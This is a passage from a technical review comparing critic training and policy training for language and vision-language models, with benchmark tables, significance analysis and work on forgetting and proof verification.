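| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 (−4.6) | 65.7 (+5.9) |
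| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 (+4.4) | 69.5 (+5.0) |

The 1.5B model's results fit the claimed asymmetry very well, and the 3B model became a worse judge as it learned to answer. At 7B, however, policy training improved judging 87% as much as critic training did, and the two trained models finished only 0.7 points apart. Chen and colleagues call the effect of policy training on judgement marginal overall, which describes their largest model poorly. They acknowledge that they tested no larger models.

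The asymmetry might plausibly shrink as models get stronger, because a model can judge a mathematics solution by solving the problem itself and comparing the final answers. This seldom works for a model that solves a fifth of the problems, but it works more often for one that solves two fifths, and policy training improves the ability to solve them. The drop at 3B doesn't fit this explanation, and three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

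These accuracies are for judging another model's solutions. Chen and colleagues also show training curves for how accurately the 1.5B model judged its own solutions, which stayed roughly flat during policy training and rose during critic training. This test changes as the model gets better at mathematics, because its solutions contain fewer and perhaps subtler mistakes. A single accuracy figure also can't show whether a model improved by catching more errors or by rejecting fewer correct solutions.

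### Judging in the middle of an answer

If learning to judge improves answers, the model may be using its judgement while it writes. Chen and colleagues tested this by having models continue flawed solutions. They collected the original 7B model's reasoning on 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite it as partial solutions of various lengths with mistakes added. Each tested model received a problem with its flawed partial solution, and had to notice the mistake or work around it to reach the right answer.

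The critic-trained model recovered clearly more often than both the original and the policy-trained model, which did only slightly better than the original. This is better evidence for a mechanism than the benchmark averages because it tests the skill that critic training should have strengthened. However, GPT-4.1 inserted the mistakes, and a model that detects another model's calculation error may still miss an error that follows from its own misunderstanding of the problem.

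Chen and colleagues also had the 1.5B model judge each of its many finished solutions to a problem, then combined the verdicts with the majority vote. The table gives accuracy with the vote alone and with the verdicts added.

| 1.5B model | AIME25 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.3 → 3.3 | 52.2 → 52.4 | 22.4 → 22.3 | 14.3 → 10.7 |
| Policy training | 0.0 → 0.0 | 54.2 → 53.0 | 23.4 → 23.6 | 15.8 → 13.6 |
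| Critic training | 3.3 → 6.7 | 55.2 → 56.4 | 25.8 → 27.2 | 16.2 → 16.2 |

Adding the verdicts of the original and policy-trained models made the final choice less accurate on balance. The critic-trained model's verdicts helped on three benchmarks and made no difference on the fourth, but the gains were small, with one more problem answered correctly on AIME25 and six more on MATH-500. Although this model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions had risen by 16.7 points, adding its verdicts on its own solutions raised the accuracy of the final choice by an average of only 1.5 points.

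### Combining the two kinds of training

Researchers were already training models on both tasks together before reinforcement learning became the usual method. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained Google's Gemma models by supervised fine-tuning, with a loss of the form

$$L = L_{\text{judging}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{answering}}$$

Each judging example consisted of a problem, a solution and the word "Yes" or "No", which in some versions followed a written check of each step. The answering examples paired problems with correct solutions. The weight $\lambda$ determined how much the answering examples counted, and setting it to zero trained the critic only to judge. To measure judgement, Zhang and colleagues had the critic choose among many solutions from a fixed model and counted how often it chose a correct one.

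Some practice at answering made the critics better judges on all the tasks tested, which were two word puzzles (sorting words and joining their last letters) and school mathematics. Too much made them worse. On school mathematics, the best weight found for answering practice was 1/4 for the 7-billion-parameter Gemma. Including step-by-step checks in the training data also made the model more likely to produce at least one correct solution among many attempts. This gain was larger on the word puzzles, where a program had written flawless checks, than in mathematics, where another language model had written them and sometimes made mistakes.

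So learning to answer can improve judgement, at least while the model continues to practise judging. Chen and colleagues' policy training contained no judging examples, and its effect on judgement depended on the size of the model. They also tried three ways of combining the two kinds of training within the same 1,000 steps. The first used both rewards in every step. The second gave the model 400 steps of critic training, then 600 of policy training. The third alternated between a few steps of policy training and a period of critic training on the solutions the model had just written. The table shows average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks for these three methods and for training on one skill alone.

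| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy training only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Critic training only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Critic training, then policy training | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Alternating raised accuracy above policy training alone by 2.5 points at 1.5B, 0.9 at 3B and 1.4 at 7B. Chen and colleagues present this as the benefit of adding judging to answering. The same table also shows what answering adds to judging: compared with critic training alone, alternating gained 1.0 points at 1.5B, nothing at 3B and 1.9 at 7B. At the two smaller sizes, following critic training with policy training did no better than continuing with critic training. It's odd that 600 steps of direct practice at solving problems added so little, which again suggests that policy training wasn't working very well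 in these experiments.

All the figures in this table measure how well the models answer. Chen and colleagues also claim in their abstract better verification than from policy training alone, but the judging accuracies in their main text are for models trained on a single skill, so it is unclear whether the 600 steps of policy training undid what the model had learned about judging.

Results on programming are less favourable to critic training alone. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a later Qwen model that reasons at length before answering, on about 23,000 programming problems. In policy training, the reward was the share of test cases that the model's program passed. In critic training, the model judged whether a different model's program was correct, which the researchers defined as passing more than 80% of its tests. They kept the total amount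 of data fixed and varied the share used for critic training.

| Share of critic training | Average of five coding scores | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.8 | 54.2 | 20.9 |
| 0% | 45.7 | 56.6 | 23.0 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 56.0 | 22.3 |
| 100% | 44.5 | 56.6 | 17.6 |

With a 20% share of critic training, the model improved by 2.4 points over the original, compared with 0.9 for policy training alone. The 8-billion-parameter version improved by 3.5 points, compared with 1.8. But critic training alone left the average slightly below its starting point, mainly because of a drop on the hard BigCodeBench problems. On LiveCodeBench, however, it matched policy training exactly. Ruan and colleagues had used LiveCodeBench to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep, so scores on it are probably somewhat inflated.

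Ruan and colleagues suggest that a model trained only to judge drifts towards commenting on solutions and loses practice at writing long ones. That is plausible for programs, where the answer is a long text that has to work as a whole. In mathematics benchmarks only the final answer counts, so a model can gain a good deal by catching one slip. The difference from Chen and colleagues' results may also have other causes. Qwen3-4B had already been trained extensively in reasoning, which leaves less latent ability for any reward to bring out. The labels may also have been mostly "incorrect". The model that wrote the programs solved only 32% of the problems, so unless the labels were rebalanced, a critic that rejected everything would have been right most of the time.

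Their best 4B model also failed to improve its results by choosing among its own programs. It wrote ten for each LiveCodeBench problem, judged each one 64 times, and submitted the one with the most approvals. Chen and colleagues' model could fall back on a majority vote over final answers, but two correct programs rarely have the same text, so here the choice depended entirely on the verdicts.

### Learning from written critiques

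These reinforcement learning experiments all reward the model for its verdict and leave it to find its own reasoning. Critique fine-tuning instead trains a model to imitate critiques written by a stronger model. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) took 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, with unreliable answers from educational websites, and had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models to produce the critique from the question and answer. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate answers from several sources. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

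| What the model learned to imitate | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| The websites' answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Website answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

These gains are much larger than those from critic training by reinforcement learning. They also seem to contradict the finding that Qwen-2.5-VL answered slightly worse after imitating the LLaVA-Critic judgements, but the models and critiques differ. Wang, Yue and Chen started from models without instruction tuning, which can improve more from almost any well-written examples. And a critique of a mathematics solution often corrects the faulty step, so it contains part of a worked solution by a stronger model. A comparison of two image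 descriptions contains much less information about how to solve problems.

GPT-4o's mathematical skill can't explain the whole gain, because all three models improved more from imitating its critiques than from imitating its answers. On DeepSeek-Math, the only model outside the Qwen family, the difference was 3.5 points. The critiques helped even though about 20% of the 50 that Wang, Yue and Chen inspected contained errors.

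Adding answering practice to critique training made these models worse at answering. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.1 after learning from critiques alone, but 54.8 when Wang, Yue and Chen mixed in 50,000 good solutions from another dataset, and 51.6 when those solutions came in a separate, later stage. In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, results were best when answering practice made up a large majority of the training, so the right balance evidently depends on the method and the data. The solutions Wang, Yue and Chen added were also less effective training data than the critiques, since training on them alone gave only 49.7.

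None of the benchmarks in this study measures judgement, although the models were trained only on critiques. When Wang, Yue and Chen had a model critique and revise its own solutions, it did worse than when it simply answered, because it missed real errors and objected to correct work. A model can apparently get better at answering by imitating critiques without learning to critique its own work reliably.

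*Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes an extreme case in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques of candidate solutions to just one problem raised its accuracy from 32.2% to 42.2%. Training it to imitate solutions to one problem lowered its accuracy to 22.9%, and even imitating a full dataset of solutions lowered it to 25.6%. One problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so most of the ten-point gain from critiques must come from abilities the model already had, as its gains from training with random rewards probably did.

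The source of the critiques seems to matter as well. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), one version of a model learned from its own critiques and another from those of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Both solved 7 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (23.3%) at the first attempt. After one round of critique and correction, the version trained on its own critiques solved 10 (33.3%) and the other solved 12 (40.0%), so the evidence for the stronger teacher's advantage is a difference of two problems.

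### A good judge that cannot answer

Nothing guarantees that a model which learns to recognise correct answers will also learn to write them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove this for a kind of critic in which the two skills look inseparable. An implicit reward model is an ordinary language model that scores an answer by how much more likely it has become to write that answer than it was before training:

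$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original one, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. To give an answer a higher score, the model has to become more likely to write it. So we might expect that it can't learn to judge without learning to answer.

Suppose a question has one correct answer, and training raises the model's probability of writing it from one in a billion to one in a million. That is an increase by a factor of 1,000, whose natural logarithm is 6.9, so the answer scores $6.9\beta$. A wrong answer whose probability hasn't changed has a ratio of 1 and scores 0. The model therefore always ranks the correct answer above the wrong one, but it would take about a million attempts, on average, to write the correct one.

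The theorem generalises this example. A model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ higher than every wrong one while its chance of answering correctly grows by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so a tiny chance can remain tiny. The argument weakens as the required lead $\delta$ grows. If the chance starts at one in a billion, a lead of $20.7\beta$ over every possible wrong answer would raise it to one half, because $e^{20.7}$ is about a billion. But a judge only has to rank the answers it receives, so it can judge correctly with a much smaller lead, or with no lead over wrong answers that nobody submits.

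Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to their start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one, which only requires confirming that each step follows an existing link. They generated networks of ten points, each with at least one such cycle, and paired a valid route with an invalid one. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on 1,000 of these pairs and tested it on 200 new ones. As an implicit reward model, it scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of the test pairs, and a version with a scalar head did so in 98.0%.

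The implicit reward model then wrote one route for each of the 1,200 networks. None was a valid cycle in any of three training runs, even for the networks it had trained on. With so few samples, its true success rate could be as high as about one in 400. Even so, the model is much better at recognising a valid route than at finding one.

There is even less reason to expect a generative critic to become good at answering, because its training raises the probability of verdicts and the reasoning behind them, but not necessarily the probability of a correct answer. When critic training does improve answers, it must do so through something the two tasks share, such as the habit of checking a calculation or the knowledge needed to follow it. Finding a Hamiltonian cycle, however, requires a search that checking one doesn't. Programming may fall between that case and the mathematics benchmarks in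 how much judging and answering share, which would fit the poor results of pure critic training in *Critique-Coder*.

Other experiments by Razin and colleagues bear on whether learning to answer improves judging. Raising the probability of one good answer doesn't necessarily raise the probability of the same answer in different words, and may lower it. They trained scalar-head and implicit reward models on the same preferences between chat answers, using six small language models. On new answers from the same source, the scalar-head models were right 75.2% of the time and the implicit models 64.6%. When GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the answers, these figures fell to 68.7% and 57.9%. The implicit models did better on some unfamiliar material, with 73.7% against 51.3% on a set of mathematics answers. In further experiments, critics that state a verdict in words handled paraphrases about as well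 as the scalar-head models did. These results suggest that a model's preferences among the answers it might write are a poor substitute for practice at reading an answer and deciding whether it is right.

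## Does judgement survive further training as a policy?

A critic may become worse at judging when it is trained further as a policy. Wang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen-2.5-VL-7B with GRPO in five ways. They used the same 40,000 comparisons for critic training as for LLaVA-Critic-R1, and about 70,000 questions on mathematics, natural images and charts for policy training.

### Five training schedules

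The table gives each model's accuracy on two reward benchmarks (VL-RewardBench and a test from the MM-RLHF project) and the average of the two. The last column is the average score on the 22 answering benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF | Judging average | Answering average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 71.8 | 61.3 | 53.38 |
| Critic only (LLaVA-Critic-R1) | 61.5 | 74.7 | 68.1 | 56.41 |
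| Policy only (ThinkLite-VL) | 47.3 | 67.0 | 57.2 | 56.72 |
| Both, mixed together | 58.6 | 71.2 | 64.9 | 55.53 |
| Critic, then policy | 58.1 | 67.6 | 62.9 | 56.53 |
| Policy, then critic (LLaVA-Critic-R1+) | 59.8 | 70.0 | 64.9 | 57.54 |

Policy training erased most of LLaVA-Critic-R1's gains as a judge. Its judging average had risen by 6.8 points but then fell by 5.2, while its answers improved by 0.12 points. The model kept 7.4 of the 10.8 points it had gained on VL-RewardBench, but its MM-RLHF score fell to 67.6%, below the 71.8% that Qwen scored before any of this training.

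Policy training also lowered the original Qwen's judging average, by 4.1 points, so the critic doesn't seem to have been unusually prone to losing its judging ability. Critic training added 6.8 points to Qwen and 7.7 to ThinkLite-VL. Each kind of training therefore had roughly the same effect on judgement regardless of earlier training. Adding the two effects to Qwen's starting score predicts 64.0 for a model with both kinds of training, and the three such models scored between 62.9 and 64.9.

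Wang and colleagues recommend policy training first and critic training second, which gave the best answers of the five. Their abstract says the resulting model, LLaVA-Critic-R1+, improves answers "without sacrificing critic quality". This is true compared with ThinkLite-VL, the policy it started from. But LLaVA-Critic-R1+ has a judging average 3.2 points below LLaVA-Critic-R1's, and on MM-RLHF it still scores lower than the original Qwen. Mixed training produced an equally good judge, but its answers were 2.0 points worse. Since the mixed model was trained on the same 110,000 examples, the extra data alone can't explain why LLaVA-Critic-R1+ answers best.

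### How large a difference the benchmarks can detect

Some of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance in which pairs the tests contain. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) has 1,250 pairs of answers, of which 749 test whether a judge notices invented details in descriptions of images, 318 involve reasoning, and 183 are general requests. The test in *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has only 170 pairs, based on ten questions from each category of a large set of human preferences.

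If a judge is right on a share $p$ of $n$ pairs, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a single model's score is about 1.4 points on VL-RewardBench and 3.5 points on MM-RLHF. The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both, so its standard error is larger, at about 2.0 points on VL-RewardBench, 4.9 on MM-RLHF and 2.6 for the average of the two benchmarks. A difference must be nearly twice its standard error to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

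| Comparison | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference needed at 95% confidence | 3.9 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Critic training of the original Qwen | +10.8 | +2.9 | +6.8 |
| Critic training of ThinkLite-VL | +12.5 | +3.0 | +7.7 |
| Policy training of the original Qwen | −3.4 | −4.8 | −4.1 |
| Policy training of LLaVA-Critic-R1 | −3.4 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1+ compared with LLaVA-Critic-R1 | −1.7 | −4.7 | −3.2 |
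| Critic training last rather than first | +1.7 | +2.4 | +2.0 |

The benefit of critic training is clear, but almost all the evidence for it comes from VL-RewardBench. On MM-RLHF, LLaVA-Critic-R1 judged 127 of the 170 pairs correctly, five more than the original Qwen. The harm from policy training is less certain. The 5.2-point loss is right at the threshold and the 4.1-point loss is below it, but together they are about 2.5 standard errors from zero, so policy training on these questions probably did damage judgement. The advantage in judging from doing critic training last could easily be chance.

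These thresholds may be too strict, because every model judged the same pairs. The standard error of the difference between two models therefore depends on how often one is right and the other wrong. If that happened on a fifth of the pairs in VL-RewardBench, the standard error would fall from 2.0 to about 1.3 points, and a loss of 3.4 would be convincing. The paper gives only total scores, so readers can't check this. On MM-RLHF, the thresholds may instead be too lenient, because its 170 pairs come from only about 50 questions, and a model that misreads an image may get several pairs wrong at once.

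Sampling error also leaves out the randomness of training. Each schedule was run only once, and a repeat might differ by a point or two. A larger test would at least remove most of the sampling error. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) has 5,211 pairs, enough for a difference of about 2 points between two models to reach the 95% standard.

The same thresholds apply to the critics that Wang and colleagues trained in other ways. The four versions of Qwen that learned to judge by imitation averaged between 61.9 and 62.5 on the two reward benchmarks, and the version trained with only a format reward averaged 62.6. None of these is distinguishable from the original model's 61.3. Reinforcement learning after imitation raised the average to between 64.5 and 67.5. The best of those models scored 77.0% on MM-RLHF, higher than LLaVA-Critic-R1, but only 57.9% on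 VL-RewardBench.

Imitation had looked much more effective on an older model. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA-Critic beat LLaVA-OneVision, the model it came from, on VL-RewardBench by 14.7 points when it scored answers one at a time and by 9.2 points when it compared them. The way they built the benchmark probably contributed to these gains. They had four small models, including a version of LLaVA-OneVision, judge a large pool of general and hallucination pairs. They kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong, then discarded those with doubtful labels, which left 932. A model that starts out wrong on nearly every pair can improve its score just by making different mistakes.

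### Other models trained to answer

Wang and colleagues also tested three other reasoning models that other teams had made from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B. They concluded that policy training significantly degrades a model's judgement, citing poor scores from these three and ThinkLite-VL. Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025) independently tested some of the same models in *SPARK*, which presents a method for training a policy and a critic together. The table compares their VL-RewardBench scores with those from Wang and colleagues. For Qwen, it uses the scores Wang and colleagues obtained when they told it to think first, because they gave the reasoning models the same instruction.

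| Model | Imitated a stronger model first? | VL-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues | MM-RLHF, Wang and colleagues | VL-RewardBench, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | – | 52.1 | 71.8 | 47.7 |
| MM-Eureka | No | 53.8 | 65.9 | 48.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL | No | 47.3 | 67.0 | not tested |
| VL-Rethinker | No | 46.1 | 61.8 | 47.1 |
| OpenVLThinker | Yes | not tested | not tested | 33.2 |
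| Vision-R1 | Yes | 29.3 | 35.3 | no score |

MM-Eureka judged slightly better than Qwen on VL-RewardBench in both sets of tests, so the conclusion is too broad. VL-Rethinker lost 6.0 points in one set and 0.6 in the other. The model and the benchmark were the same, so the difference must come from the test procedure, such as the prompt's wording or how a program extracts the verdict from the output.

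The two models that lost the most were first trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning. One of them, Vision-R1, imitated DeepSeek-R1. The three models that went straight to reinforcement learning lost 6 points or less on VL-RewardBench. Two models are too few to prove that imitation causes the damage, and their training data also differed from the others'. But that explanation would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that imitation made Qwen's ordinary answers slightly worse, while reinforcement learning on the same comparisons improved them. Because Vision-R1 had both kinds of training, it shouldn't count as evidence about reinforcement learning alone.

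### Lost judgement or lost format?

Vision-R1 scored 29.3% and 35.3% on tests where random guessing would score about 50%. The low score on VL-RewardBench may not indicate a problem with its output, because the benchmark uses pairs that small models tend to get wrong. Li and colleagues measured 28.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B, an older related model that was also used to help select the pairs. By contrast, Google's Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly sampled pairs of the same kinds.

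That explanation doesn't work for MM-RLHF, because nobody selected its pairs for difficulty. Vision-R1 judged 60 of the 170 pairs correctly. Guessing would get about 85 right, with a standard error of 6.5, so a model that had lost its judgement and chose at random would very rarely score as low as 60. Either Vision-R1 systematically preferred the worse answer, or many of its outputs contained no verdict that the scoring program could count.

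The second possibility fits the numbers fairly well. If Vision-R1 judged exactly as well as Qwen but only some of its verdicts counted, its scores would imply that 56% counted on VL-RewardBench (29.3/52.1) and 49% on MM-RLHF (35.3/71.8). These shares are similar, as expected if a single fault in its output caused both low scores. The fault could be verdicts in the wrong form, or a habit of calling the answers equally good. The prompt allows ties, but every pair in VL-RewardBench has a preferred answer, so a tie there is always wrong.

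Other low scores on the MM-RLHF test suggest a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues, who built the test, measured 24% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. LLaVA-Critic was right 35% of the time when it compared two answers and 45% when it scored each answer separately. Zhang and colleagues attribute LLaVA-Critic's low scores to training data made up mostly of conversations and natural images, but they also note that a vision-language model used directly as a judge must be good at following instructions.

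Vision-R1 did slightly better than Qwen on the 22 answering benchmarks, where Wang and colleagues used the same instructions to think first and box the final answer. So if Vision-R1 stopped following the required format, it did so only when judging. OpenVLThinker's decline was also selective. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it scored 14.5 points below Qwen on VL-RewardBench but 2.7 points above it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the text benchmark RewardBench.

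Separate counts of unreadable and tied verdicts would settle the question, but Wang and colleagues don't report them. The answer matters because a critic that judges well in the wrong format may need only a better prompt or a more tolerant scoring program, whereas one that can no longer detect mistakes needs more training.

### A second comparison on the same model

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, using policy training, critic training or both. They measured its answering ability by its average score on seven benchmarks of mathematics and reasoning with images.

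| Training | Answering average | VL-RewardBench | Its mathematics part | RewardBench 2 | Its mathematics part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 47.7 | 35.5 | 45.8 | 38.8 |
| Policy only | 55.2 | 51.5 | 62.1 | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Critic only | 53.7 | 53.9 | 62.7 | 48.1 | 39.3 |
| Both | 56.5 | 54.4 | 63.9 | 48.9 | 43.7 |

The critic-only row supports the main claim about LLaVA-Critic-R1. A different team found that critic training improved the same model's answers by 4.6 points, three quarters of the gain from policy training. This makes it much less likely that the LLaVA-Critic-R1 result was an accident of one training run, but it doesn't resolve the doubts about Qwen models, which can improve under meaningless rewards.

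The effect of policy training on judgement seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. Policy training raised Qwen's score from 42.0 to 50.0 on Liu and colleagues' average of the four judging columns. More than four fifths of this gain comes from the mathematics part of VL-RewardBench, where the original model scored only 35.5%. That starting score is suspiciously low, because Li and colleagues added the reasoning pairs without filtering them through small models, and all 16 models they tested, including the older Qwen2-VL-7B, scored above 50% on them. Some of the original model's verdicts in the new tests were probably unreadable. Policy training and critic training raised the score to almost the same level, which also suggests that both fixed a fault in the model's output.

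Without that column, policy training raised the average from 44.1 to 46.0. So judgement survived policy training in these experiments, and may have improved slightly. The different result for ThinkLite-VL could be due to the training questions, the length of training or the judging prompts, but the two papers overlap too little to say which. Policy training had equally mixed effects on judgement in text models, where the direction changed with model size.

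The two papers also disagree about mixed training. Wang and colleagues found that it produced worse answers than either kind of training alone, while Liu and colleagues found that it produced better ones. As a judge, the mixed model scored 3.2 points below the critic-only model in Wang's paper and half a point above it on VL-RewardBench in Liu's, but this disagreement is within sampling error.

Liu and colleagues' full method, SPARK, makes new judging exercises from the model's own marked answers at each step. It scored 62.7% on VL-RewardBench and averaged 58.8 on answering, both the highest in the table. But neither SPARK nor the simpler runs trained a finished critic only on answering, so the 5.2-point loss in LLaVA-Critic-R1 after such training has still been observed in only one run.

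### A model that kept its judgement

Only one of the two versions of Xiaomi's MiMo-VL had been through reinforcement learning, so comparing them is another way to test how policy training affects judgement. Wang and colleagues measured how well both versions judged, then trained each as a critic.

| Version of MiMo-VL | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 61.8 | 70.5 | 66.2 |
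| Supervised, then critic training | 67.4 | 77.6 | 72.5 |
| With reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| With reinforcement learning, then critic training | 66.4 | 78.8 | 72.6 |

The version trained with reinforcement learning judged only 1.4 points worse than the supervised one, well within sampling error. Critic training then brought both to practically the same level. This is good evidence that critic training improves judgement outside the Qwen family. Llama's answers were slightly better, but without judging scores for it, we can't tell whether its judgement was also better.

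In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Xiaomi's reinforcement learning had also preserved the model's other abilities. They compared reasoning models with their base models on six tests outside mathematics and reasoning, including text recognition, judgements of image quality and resistance to distorted images. Reasoning models based on Qwen2.5-VL generally did worse than their base models, but MiMo-VL scored close to its supervised version. They suggest that this is because Xiaomi's reinforcement learning covered several kinds of task at once, including some with preference-based rewards. They can't confirm this because Xiaomi hasn't published exactly how it combined them.

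### Why reinforcement learning causes forgetting

Judging is one of many abilities that a policy reward leaves out. Let $J(\theta)$ be a model's judging accuracy as a smooth function of its weights $\theta$. A small update $\Delta\theta$ changes it by approximately

$$\Delta J \approx \nabla_\theta J \cdot \Delta\theta$$

The policy reward determines $\Delta\theta$ regardless of $\nabla_\theta J$. If answering and judging draw on the same skill, the product of the two vectors may be positive, and judgement improves without any practice. If an update shifts the model's output towards a style that suits answers but not verdicts, the product is negative and judgement gets worse. Nothing in the training corrects this, so small losses can add up over hundreds of steps. Because the product can have either sign, this may explain why results have differed so much across models and training questions.

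Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on rewards for reasoning and tracked its general abilities. After about 100 steps it had fallen behind the original model, and its perception score eventually dropped by 7%.

Phan and colleagues also point out that the divergence penalty in GRPO covers only the current task and doesn't guarantee that other abilities will survive. Developers of reasoning models often weaken or remove it anyway, because it discourages exploration of new solutions.

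Older research on forgetting offers several alternatives. One method estimates which weights mattered most for earlier tasks and penalises changes to them. Another trains the model to keep giving the outputs it gave before. A third, called replay, mixes examples of the earlier tasks into the new training. Replaying judging examples adds a component to $\Delta\theta$ that points towards higher $J$. Phan and colleagues describe replay as a consistently strong baseline. OpenAI used a related method for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, by mixing the original language-modelling objective into the reinforcement learning.

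### How much to replay

Replay requires deciding how much weight to give each task. Too little replay allows forgetting, and too much leaves less training for the new skill. Phan and colleagues found that some rewards stop improving up to three times sooner than others. The format reward levelled off after about 50 steps, and further training on it was largely wasted.

Their method, RECAP, adjusts the weights during training. For each objective $k$, it computes the average loss $\mu_k$ over the latest window of steps, the average $\tilde\mu_k$ over the window before it, and the variation $\sigma_k$ of the loss across both. From these it calculates two quantities and a weight:

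$$c_k = \frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad i_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k + \tilde\mu_k}, \qquad \lambda_k = K\,\frac{e^{(c_k+i_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(c_j+i_j)/T}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of objectives, and the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weights differ. If the loss is still falling, $c_k$ is greater than 1, and if the loss is erratic, $i_k$ is large. Objectives that are improving or unstable therefore get more weight than those that have settled.

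Suppose a format objective has settled, with $c = 1$ and $i = 0$, while an accuracy objective has $c = 1.1$ and $i = 0.3$. At the default temperature of 5, their weights are 0.96 and 1.04. At a temperature of 1, they are 0.80 and 1.20. The default therefore changes the weights only slightly, and much of the benefit may come from replaying general data at all. With the full method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B ended about 2% above its original level on general abilities instead of falling below it. Its reasoning improved at least as much as with reasoning rewards alone, and its explanations became shorter.

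The general abilities in this study did not include judging. The closest thing to a test of replay for judgement is the mixed training by Wang and colleagues, in which judging examples made up 36% of the data. Compared with policy training alone, it raised the judging average by 7.7 points and lowered the answering average by 1.2. They tried only that proportion. A smaller share might have preserved most of the judgement while reducing answer quality less, as in *Critique-Coder*, where a 20% share of critic training gave better programs than 50%.

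Replay also works when a developer trains a judge and wants it to remain a capable general model. *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a text-only judge and included general instruction data for this purpose. The model's average on four judging benchmarks rose from 57.3 to 72.1. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, stayed about level, at 74.5 compared with 73.2. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 3 points. RISE-Judge, another judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, improved to 61.6 on the judging benchmarks but scored only 44.2 on IFEval. The two judges also learned from different judging data by different methods, so the instruction data may not account for the whole difference.

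## Can one model be improved as judge and as author in turn?

Instead of protecting a critic's judgement during policy training, a developer can return to critic training afterwards and repeat the cycle. Alternating in this way gave small text models slightly better answers than policy training alone. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and taught it to write and check mathematical proofs in ordinary language. (This Shao led the work on the first *DeepSeekMath*, and is not the first author of *Spurious Rewards*.)

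A program can't grade a proof by comparing it with a stored answer, because many proof problems have no final answer and faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct one. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek observed that models trained on final answers often accepted invalid proofs, even ones with obvious errors. These models had almost no generation-verification gap, meaning they checked proofs hardly any better than they wrote them. A model being trained to write proofs can't learn much from such a verifier, so the team trained the verifier first.

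### Learning to grade proofs

The team collected 17,503 competition problems from the Art of Problem Solving website. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians graded a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scored 0.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults it finds, and gives a score $s'$. If the mathematicians' score is $s$, the reward is

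$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ checks the layout, as in LLaVA-Critic-R1's training. Because the two parts multiply here instead of adding, a correct score in the wrong layout earns nothing.

The reward gives partial credit for near misses, but this doesn't encourage the verifier to give a middle score when it is unsure whether a proof is perfect or worthless. If a proof has a 70% chance of being perfect and is otherwise worthless, a score of 1 earns 0.7 on average, while a score of 0.5 earns 0.5.

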